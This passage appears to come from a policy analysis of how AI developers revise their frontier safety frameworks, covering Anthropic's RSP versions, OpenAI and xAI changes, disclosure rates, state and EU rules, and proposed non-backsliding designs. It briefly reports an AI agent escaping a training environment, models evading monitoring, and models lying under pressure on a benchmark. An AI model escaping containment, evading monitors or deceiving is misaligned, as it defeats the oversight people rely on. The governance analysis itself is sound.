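*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, also found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. Many of the frameworks contained little to weaken. The median score was 18%, and no developer reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. A developer that has not set such a limit can accept more risk without amending its framework.

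### What developers disclose about their changes

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn of it. The account passes the strict test if it identifies the change and its direction, and the lenient test if it just names the kind of commitment involved. For example, Microsoft used to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence", which passes the lenient test but fails the strict one.

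Across the eight revisions that came with a written account, 64% of material changes failed the strict test and 30% failed even the lenient one. Under the strict test, developers left out 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient test, the rates were 33% and 30%. So developers mention the areas they weakened about as often as the areas they strengthened, but they are less likely to make the direction clear when the change is a weakening. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since changelog writers may simply be more interested in what they have added.

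Longer accounts did not help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to about 14,000 words but had only three items, and it did not identify two-thirds of the changes. OpenAI's was a seventh as long, with twelve items, and did somewhat better. The most reliable form is a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions, and Zhu leaves these out of the 64%. But a redline does not show which edits matter, and Anthropic did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

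Developers sometimes change a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with altered text under the same label or web address, and two of these had material changes.

The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human coder. Anthropic's Claude language models did the first pass and all the independent checks, and Anthropic is one of the companies under study. Zhu also wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. The models agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction, but much less well on whether the developer had announced it.

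The lenient figure is the least reliable. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, while the strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%. No comparable study of other regulated industries exists, so nobody knows whether these rates are unusually high.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to the text that Zhu reproduces, if a model still in training became capable enough to need stricter security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place.

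By then, Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause. In the first version of its framework, from 2023, it promised to pause whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to make them safe. Version 2.0 let the chief executive and another senior official approve interim measures instead of a pause, and Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what other companies do. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to doing unless others do too. A narrower set of promises depends on competitors. One applies if Anthropic is about to finish a model that could replace all its own researchers and has clear evidence that no rival is close. Anthropic must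 then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it has a significant lead. None of these promises requires a delay if a rival with weak safeguards is close behind.

Anthropic also took on new duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers its models pose and why it thinks the benefits justify them. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model above the threshold for automated research and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals for safety work that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

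This looks a little like compensated renegotiation, but Anthropic chose both what to withdraw and what to offer in return. It did not need anyone who had relied on the pause to agree that the reports were equivalent.

Anthropic announced that it had dropped its commitment to pause and explained the change at length. It was less open about smaller changes. Its account did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had loosened its commitments on security audits and moved them to a separate compliance document.

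### Reasons for the change and objections to it

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. One was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials give better evidence, but take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Another was that governments had acted more slowly on safety than Anthropic had hoped.

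The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future requirements loosely enough to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

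Anthropic argues more broadly that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. It says that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Players in the laboratory test of ratchets held back out of a similar fear of free-riders.

This is a good argument against promising to pause regardless of what rivals do, but it gives much less support to the other changes that weakened the framework in version 3.0. Keeping a list of worrying capabilities, for example, takes little effort and does not become harder when a competitor is careless.

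The timing is also familiar from other fields. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", which means before the old promises became hard to keep.

Critics object that reports and roadmaps provide information about danger but do not oblige anyone to stop. Under the new policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risks are acceptable. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, only if their case depends heavily on the risks other developers already create.

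Some sceptics had argued years earlier that the policy did not strictly require Anthropic to pause and that the company was unlikely to do so. If they were right, the original promise offered less protection than the public had reason to think, so the rewrite removed less than it seemed to.

One defence of the rewrite is that voluntary policies serve mainly as a trial run for regulation. Once several companies use a safeguard, governments can require it more easily, even if the companies' promises can be broken. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first, and that early laws drew on the same principles.

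Anthropic also credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against weapons-related requests. The policy did this by making safeguards a condition of launching a model. The roadmap's goals are not conditions for launch or anything else, but Anthropic hopes the embarrassment of missing a public goal will create similar pressure.

### Four more versions by July

Anthropic issued four more versions in the next five months, each with a redline. It described version 3.1, of April 2026, as two minor clarifications and some small edits. Zhu traced 61 commitments through that revision and found 56 unchanged, four weaker and one new. The redline showed all five changes, but Anthropic did not identify two of them in its written summaries.

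Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This made the policy stricter because the company's managers no longer have sole control over who examines their work. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for helping to create new chemical or biological weapons.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the latest in the company's log, took effect on 8 July. It made some duties stricter and others looser. Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, but it no longer has to show the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance, only to at least 200 employees. The new version also revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research, for the second time in three months.

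Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) rewords that threshold to require either that models could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI probably caused the rate of progress to double. The rate must double relative to both what Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI.

Suppose the fastest past rate of progress was 10 units a year, and a chip shortage would have cut this year's rate to 5 without AI's help. If AI tools raise this year's rate to 12, it is more than double what it would have been, but only 20% above the old record. The threshold is not met until the rate reaches 20.

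Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, and that progress held steady by opposing forces will probably stay steady. That is plausible, but the same threshold also determines when some Risk Reports need outside review and when the promises about competitors apply. Narrowing it therefore postpones several other duties, including the only remaining duties to delay.

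Version 3.4 has something close to a non-regression clause. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time" compared with its existing protections. In the roadmap, it makes a softer promise to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious just because it cannot achieve it.

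However, Anthropic can delete either passage. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

### A pause without a promise to pause

On 30 November 2026, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reported that the company had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the systems that detect misuse, and had limited its own employees' use of one model.

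Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the training delay, and that it could last longer if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January.

Supporters of the rewrite can fairly point out that Anthropic paused although its policy did not appear to require it. Version 3.1 had stated explicitly that the company remained free to pause. The delay does not seem to have worried investors. Anthropic's shares, which had started trading only eleven days earlier, rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

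But outsiders have no standard to apply to a voluntary pause. Under version 2.2, they could have asked whether the required security was in place before training resumed. This pause ends when Anthropic is satisfied. Evaluators from METR and other organisations now work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, so they may be able to tell the public whether Anthropic has made progress. They do not decide when training resumes.

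One short pause is also weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if stopping meant losing its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei proposes legislation instead, including a rule that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety has improved to match. This resembles the unilateral commitment Anthropic had until February, but it would also apply to every competitor.

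*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes some of the proposals but calls the standard that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". Earlier in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

### OpenAI's rival clause and xAI's silence

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk or critical-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI disclosed this clause in its changelog, and Zhu uses it as an example of a weakening that the developer announced.

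If OpenAI ever relies on the clause, it can relax its safeguards without amending the framework. A ratchet that compared each version of the text with the previous one would not detect this, so it would have had to block the clause when OpenAI introduced it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. If one company drops a safeguard and a second follows, a third can cite both to justify doing the same. When developers weaken their commitments in response to each other, the danger grows, as it does when countries weaken their climate pledges in turn.

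OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing, but version 2 of its framework leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI did not list this change among the twelve items in the changelog. In August 2026, it announced another rewrite of the framework, which Zhu's comparison does not cover.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has revised its framework four times without publishing any account of what changed. In 2025 it weakened a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Until June 2026, it also had one of the few numerical limits in any framework. It would deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The June version replaced that figure with a general requirement to judge whether each risk is acceptable.

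The old limit of one half was very lenient, and xAI could reasonably have wanted a better test. But outsiders could check the old rule with a published benchmark, and only xAI can apply the new one.

### What the law requires when a developer amends its framework

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers that materially modify their frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Zhu notes that the statute does not define "material modification". As Zhu describes the rule, a developer could also apply a weaker framework for almost a month before anyone outside learned of it. Anthropic's own policy is stricter on timing and requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

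Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must review their frameworks at least once a year. They must attach to each update a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The AI Office can therefore compare the old and new texts, although a changelog can meet the requirement with general statements, without identifying individual weakenings.

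As Zhu describes them, neither set of rules forbids a developer to weaken its framework. The comparison does not cover New York's RAISE Act, which also requires developers to publish frameworks, though a duty to publish does not by itself stop a developer from weakening one. According to the legal publication Lawfare, both state laws apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

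The Californian statute is stricter about breaches. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, although what counts as a violation is unclear. A developer that expects to miss a commitment is therefore better off rewriting it first, which requires only an explanation. The fine may not matter much to the largest developers, such as Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November.

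So far, the duty to justify changes has not visibly improved disclosure. By the strict test, developers failed to identify 60% of material changes in their accounts of the three revisions completed before 2026, and 67% in their accounts of the five completed since. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, and some companies may explain their changes better as regulators begin to ask questions. Zhu found no account of xAI's June 2026 revision, which came after the statute took effect. The lack of an account does not by itself prove a violation, partly because the statute does not define its central term.

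It may also be unclear which document the law protects. Anthropic handles these legal requirements partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The compliance framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts the framework, so readers cannot check the changelog against them. A law that barred companies from weakening their compliance documents might still let Anthropic weaken the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its promises about when to delay a model.

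## Whether a similar rule could govern AI safety frameworks

California and the European Union make developers publish or report changes to their safety frameworks, but neither stops them from weakening a commitment. Legislators or companies could adopt a stricter rule from trade or climate law. Compensated renegotiation requires a party that can claim compensation when a commitment is withdrawn, a shared way to value that commitment, and a credible threat of retaliation. A non-backsliding clause requires a measure for comparing the old commitment with the new one, and an adjudicator to apply it. A safety framework protects the public, and the developer that wrote it can change it alone, so it is unclear how these conditions would be met. There seems to be no published analysis that tests safety frameworks against them, so the comparison here is original except where it credits a proposal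 to someone else.

### Who could claim compensation

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the public lost whatever protection the promise gave. The public had no contract with Anthropic and no negotiator, so someone else would have to claim compensation on its behalf.

| Possible creditor | What it could withdraw | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Market access, government contracts | They need a law that gives them this power |
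| Customers | Their business | They want stronger models, and most of the harm would fall on others |
| Investors | Capital, votes | They profit from speed |
| Rival developers | Their own safety commitments | Their retaliation would add to the danger |
| Insurers | Cover, or low premiums | They pay only a small part of a catastrophic loss |

Rival developers look most like the exporters in trade law, because they have made promises of their own and can take them back. But they would gain customers and time if Anthropic paused, so what they lost when its promise to pause ended was a commercial advantage. Compensating them for that would not help the public. If they retaliated by weakening their own frameworks, the public would lose protection a second time, and Anthropic would face less pressure to be careful.

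Customers could gain an enforceable claim by writing a developer's safety framework into their contracts. A bank, for example, could buy access to a model on condition that the developer keeps a particular version of the framework in force. But the bank mainly cares about its own data and service, and would have little reason to give up a better model because the developer had loosened a rule about biological weapons.

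If an AI developer weakened its safety framework, its insurer could charge it more, which would at least put a price on the change. But insurers cap what they pay, so if a policy covers $1 billion and a disaster could cost $500 billion, the premium reflects at most 0.2% of the loss.

Victims could also sue for negligence. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often judge reasonable care by what similar companies do. A safeguard that most developers adopt voluntarily can therefore become a standard for all of them, including one that later drops it. But if the whole industry drops it, the standard of care may fall too.

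Employees are another possible creditor, since skilled researchers are scarce and can leave. Amodei says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in it. Mowshowitz likes this request but suspects that some candidates name a safety measure to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the measure matters to recruits.

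Of these groups, only regulators have the job of acting for the public. The EU's AI Office already receives framework updates from developers that sign the code of practice. To act as a creditor, it would also need something it could withdraw when an update weakens a commitment.

### A unit for capability is easier than a unit for safety

Negotiators can compare tariffs in percentages and climate pledges in tonnes. The promises in an AI safety framework have no obvious common unit, because they include testing models, guarding them against theft, publishing reports and stopping training. In principle, a judge could convert each promise into a change in the chance of a catastrophe, but nobody can measure that chance with much confidence.

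In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders suggested a unit for a related purpose, limiting how capable models become. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki proposed shared limits based on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

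Perplexity is at least quantitative, but OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase, as Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Other developers cannot repeat the test without that text, and scores on different texts are not comparable. An outside body could hold a common test set, provided no developer trained on it.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks, including that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for doing tasks well.

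*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures Kaplan used to compare OpenAI models by loss, from which perplexity is calculated, and by Anthropic's own score for overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 for capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, which makes it look more advanced, but it scores 137 and o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

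Kaplan also objects that a developer could make its loss look worse while barely weakening the model. Brazil did something similar when it kept its percentage target while permitting more emissions. A limit on the first stage of training would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk that models act against human intentions. Kaplan would therefore also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

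Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. A ratchet could use this measure, because everyone could see that a developer had weakened its commitment if it raised its limit on capabilities spending from 60% of its computing power to 70%.

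These measures would help determine how fast a developer is moving, or whether a model has reached the point where a commitment applies. A rule also needs someone to judge whether a new safeguard protects people as well as the one it replaces, because the measures would not show that.

### What an outside judge can see

METR has already acted as an outside assessor at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers advance faster. That concern is reasonable,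 but the public has to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence.

The evaluators also work there with Anthropic's agreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a plan for them to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor how much of the company's research is done by AI. The plan did not mention giving them the power to reject an amendment to the safety framework.

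### A list of every weakening

Zhu proposes an enumeration duty, which would legally require a developer to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. The developer could still weaken any commitment, as long as it disclosed each weakening.

The list would have made no difference to the end of Anthropic's pause promise, which Anthropic had already announced. But it would also have had to include the 58 material changes in version 3.0 that Anthropic's account did not clearly identify.

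The duty might have mattered more for version 2.0, when Anthropic softened the pause promise without saying so in its account of the changes. A complete list of them would have let critics object to the softer promise well over a year before Anthropic removed it.

This would be the easiest of the five designs to enforce, because anyone with both versions can check the list. Zhu notes that the EU's AI Office already has what it needs to make that check. But a redline would automatically satisfy the duty without showing which edits matter. A developer could also describe a mixed change as an improvement, or move a commitment to another document.

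A legislature could discourage omissions by providing that an unlisted weakening has no effect. The old commitment would then remain in force. In California, a company can face a fine for violating its own framework, so a developer that followed the new text would risk a fine. Zhu does not propose this penalty, and it would work only for frameworks that the law covers.

### Notice before a weakening takes effect

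No one seems to have published a proposal for a fixed waiting period before a developer can weaken its framework. Viet Nam's temporary standstill clause, which required 90 days' notice, offers a model. If Anthropic had given that notice on 24 February 2026, the date on version 3.0 of its framework, the pause promise would have stayed in force until 25 May.

Anthropic would probably have gone ahead anyway, since nobody had the power to stop it. The three-month delay would have given customers, employees and regulators time to respond while the old promise still applied, but three months is very little time for a legislature. Amodei wrote in June that policy "moves very slowly" while AI advances "at a lightning pace", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

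California could enforce such a rule by amending its existing one to require developers to publish a weakening before they apply it, rather than after. A developer could also adopt the rule voluntarily, but it would have to apply the waiting period to changes to the notice clause itself. Otherwise it could delete that clause and then immediately weaken the rest of its framework without notice.

Developers could evade the rule by always having a notice pending. WTO members do something similar when they reserve the right to renegotiate before every three-year period, without naming a product. To prevent this, the notice should contain the exact new text and expire if the developer does not adopt it promptly. Even then, a company that plans its models many months ahead could give notice long before a promise took effect, so the rule would mainly constrain developers that decide to weaken a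 promise at the last moment.

### A swap of equal protective value

A stricter rule, closer to Article XXVIII of the GATT, would let a developer weaken one commitment only if it strengthened another by as much. An outside evaluator would decide whether the two changes were equal. No one appears to have published a version of this design for AI either.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that Anthropic will build a model it cannot yet secure, and that pausing would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. A promise to pause would reduce the expected risk by 0.2 points if Anthropic were certain to keep it, but by only 0.05 points if the chance of that were one in four. If new duties to publish reports would reduce the risk by 0.1 points, an evaluator would approve replacing the promise with those duties only if they doubted that Anthropic would keep the promise.

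If the evaluator discounted a promise by the chance that the developer would break it, a less trusted developer could offer less in return for permission to weaken its promises. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to value every promise as if the developer were certain to keep it. Trade negotiators do roughly the same. The factors that the GATT's legal adviser listed in 1988 do not include the chance that a government would have broken its tariff binding.

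The evaluator's authority could come from a statute or from the company's own rules. Anthropic, for example, could let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a change that weakens its safety framework, as the Trust already can for a Risk Report. A developer might still evade the rule by making easy promises now to trade in later, or by choosing a sympathetic evaluator.

### Whether the risk reports were compensation

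Anthropic may seem to have compensated the public for removing its promise to pause, because the same version of its safety framework introduced Risk Reports. The difference between a report and a pause matters little, since trade law also allows compensation of another kind. For example, a country can lower its duty on motorcycles to make up for raising its duty on bicycles. The reports are also valuable because a government that learns about a danger from one may be able to act on it.

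They were not compensation in the trade-law sense, though, because no counterparty agreed to the exchange or could take anything back if the offer was too small.

In trade law, a principal supplier also normally gets negotiating rights over whatever it receives as compensation. Anthropic, by contrast, kept the right to revise its reporting duties unilaterally, and within months it had strengthened some and loosened another.

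The reports were closer to a unilateral offer made alongside a withdrawal. An evaluator applying the swap rule would have had to decide how much more protection the reports gave than whatever Anthropic would have published anyway, and whether information without a duty to act on it could be worth as much as a duty to stop.

### A legal floor

A legislature could set minimum requirements that no revision of a safety framework may go below. Amodei now proposes federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and rules to pace the most advanced development. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and says that compliance should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points.

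The effect of a legal floor in February 2026 would have depended on what it required. A law that required only testing and publication would have allowed version 3.0. A law that banned training models above some capability level without adequate security would have made the change much less important. Anthropic could still have deleted its promise, but the law would have bound both it and its rivals to the same duty.

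That equal treatment is the main advantage over a ratchet, which holds each developer to its own past promises. A ratchet restricts Anthropic because it once promised to pause, but not a competitor that never made such a promise.

A legislature would still have to decide how strict to be. If it required protection against the most capable state hackers, which RAND considers currently impossible, it might stop every leading American developer until government agencies could help. A weaker requirement might allow what the old promise was meant to prevent. A regulator with access to the models could enforce the floor, but companies might design models to stay just below the threshold or train them abroad. The legislature could also lower the floor later, as Congress did when it cancelled appliance standards that the Department of Energy could not have weakened.

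### Promises that bind only while rivals match them

Anthropic objected that the old promise applied regardless of what competitors did. A reciprocal promise would apply only while competitors accepted the same restriction. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too.

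With a reciprocal clause, Anthropic might not have needed to delete its pause promise in February. The promise could have stayed in the framework, suspended until rivals matched it. But somebody would have had to decide what counted as a match, because developers set different thresholds and only some name conditions for halting development.

Public support would not have been enough to bring the promise back into force. On 12 September 2026, after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google DeepMind all endorsed its general direction within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But they had not agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their proposal would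 otherwise look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour.

Anthropic has since decided on its own to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, although Amodei had called for 60 days, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. A reciprocal clause could set 14 days as the unconditional minimum and lengthen the wait, up to 60 days, as more rivals joined. If one rival left, the wait would shorten, but not below 14 days.

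Each developer would need proof that the others were complying. Evaluators inside several companies could provide it, and Amodei says a White House accord has called for similar access across the industry. A developer that wanted to leave could still claim that a rival's safeguards were inadequate. Unless the clause named someone to judge such claims, any participant could use one as an excuse to leave when the restriction became burdensome.

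### Borrowing from climate and ozone treaties

Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* considers the climate treaty as a model for an international agreement on AI. The article acknowledges that countries writing their own pledges could promise little and rely on others, and that the United States and China may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on climate. It reports that most experts who compare the two fields would prefer an international scientific body that monitors AI to a treaty, but says a broad agreement would still have symbolic value.

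If companies had to show progression in the same way, Anthropic could have pointed in February to the commitments that version 3.0 added, and critics could have pointed to the larger number that it weakened, removed or moved. Without a unit for measuring progression, the rule would not have settled the argument.

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. Some writers on climate and AI want a future AI agreement to make exit costly too, for instance by limiting market access or linking withdrawal to liability. A government could apply the idea to safety frameworks by refusing to buy models from any developer without an acceptable commitment to pause. The rule would have to cover developers that never made a commitment as well as those that withdrew one, because otherwise companies could avoid exclusion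 by never committing.

### Correcting mistakes without lowering protection

AI developers had little experience when they wrote their first frameworks, so some of the commitments in them were probably mistaken, such as the thresholds that Anthropic later found ambiguous. Wildeford argues that good rules are hard to write in advance. If a ratchet locked in every early commitment, voluntary policies would be much less useful as a trial run for regulation.

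A list or a notice period would not prevent corrections. A swap would let a developer replace a bad test with a better one of similar strictness, as the Department of Energy did when it converted its air conditioner standard to a new test. xAI could have replaced its honesty benchmark in the same way, without giving up a numerical limit.

A non-backsliding rule is harder to apply when a commitment is impossible to meet and no replacement offers the same protection. A regulator could then publicly approve a weaker commitment and explain why, much as WTO members can authorise a renegotiation in special circumstances.

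Developers could also write the conditions for relaxing a commitment into the original text. OpenAI's proposed limits work this way. If a company promises not to pass a limit until it can show adequate monitoring, it does not weaken its commitment by passing the limit once it meets that condition. But if the company itself decides whether the monitoring is adequate, it can relax the limit whenever it likes without amending its framework.

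An example from Wildeford shows why an outside decision is useful. In 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, and in 2025 it withdrew the promise, citing competition and a more complex world. Wildeford allows that the change may have been justified, but outsiders can struggle to tell a sensible correction from a convenient retreat. A duty to offer something in exchange would not fully solve this problem, but a company that has found a real mistake should often be able to propose a better safeguard.

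### If developers respond with vaguer promises

AI developers could respond to a ratchet by replacing numbers with words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable", and their lawyers would probably advise them to. Players in the laboratory test responded in a similar way, by starting with smaller contributions.

This is a strong argument against a ratchet that covers every sentence of a framework, but a weaker one against lists and notice periods, which place little burden on a developer unless it has something embarrassing to disclose. A law could reduce the problem by requiring every framework to include specific commitments, so that a company could not avoid the rule by leaving them out.

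Developers could also choose which commitments a ratchet covers, as CPTPP members do when they divide their restrictions between two lists. Anthropic could put its promise to maintain equal or stronger protection against some chemical and biological risks on the covered list and leave an experimental testing method off it. Outsiders would then know which promises they could rely on. If a company covered none of its commitments, customers and recruits would at least know that.

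### Handing the lead to someone else

If a ratchet had kept Anthropic's pause promise in force, a less careful developer might have overtaken the company, as Anthropic feared. OpenAI paused in September after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, and said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

A common legal floor removes most of this problem within one country, but not between countries. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If American developers were eight months ahead and Chinese developers kept working, a six-month pause by all American developers would cut their lead to two months, and a ten-month pause would put them two months behind. Nobody knows the exact size of the lead, so a cautious government might allow only a short pause.

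The leading company can also benefit from the fear of losing its lead, because a rule that slowed every company equally would tend to preserve their current ranking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. This advantage does not make the safety argument wrong, but it is a good reason not to let the leading companies choose the limit or who judges compliance.

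The strength of the objection also depends on the commitment. A developer could lose its lead by keeping an unconditional promise to stop training, but not by publishing a list of changes that weaken its framework, or by continuing to test for dangerous capabilities, unless the tests caused long delays.

### When coordination becomes a cartel

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some types automatically, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead warns that a coordinated pause could fall into that category, because companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

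Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. An engineering association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the US Supreme Court rejected the argument. A court might treat catastrophic AI risk differently, but a company would need years of litigation to find out, and could have to pay triple damages if it lost.

Felstead considers the antitrust risk of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the antitrust risk is low. A formal agreement is much riskier. Separate contracts with a common auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output. Commitments,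 verification and penalties make a pause more reliable, but they also help prove that the companies made an agreement.

Reciprocal promises are therefore the most exposed of the five designs. A company makes no agreement with a competitor when it lists the changes that weaken its framework, gives notice of them or submits them to its own evaluator. Pachocki's suggestion that each developer adopt common limits individually might also reduce the risk, although the companies would be discussing those limits in public.

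Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint is based on the companies' public statements. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that they claim a slowdown could harm paying subscribers. If they succeed, companies could face legal risk even for replying publicly to a rival's proposal.

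AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) argues that existing law already gives the companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

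Felstead does not want a general exemption either, and would prefer Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. Companies that obeyed such a law would not be conspiring with each other. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.
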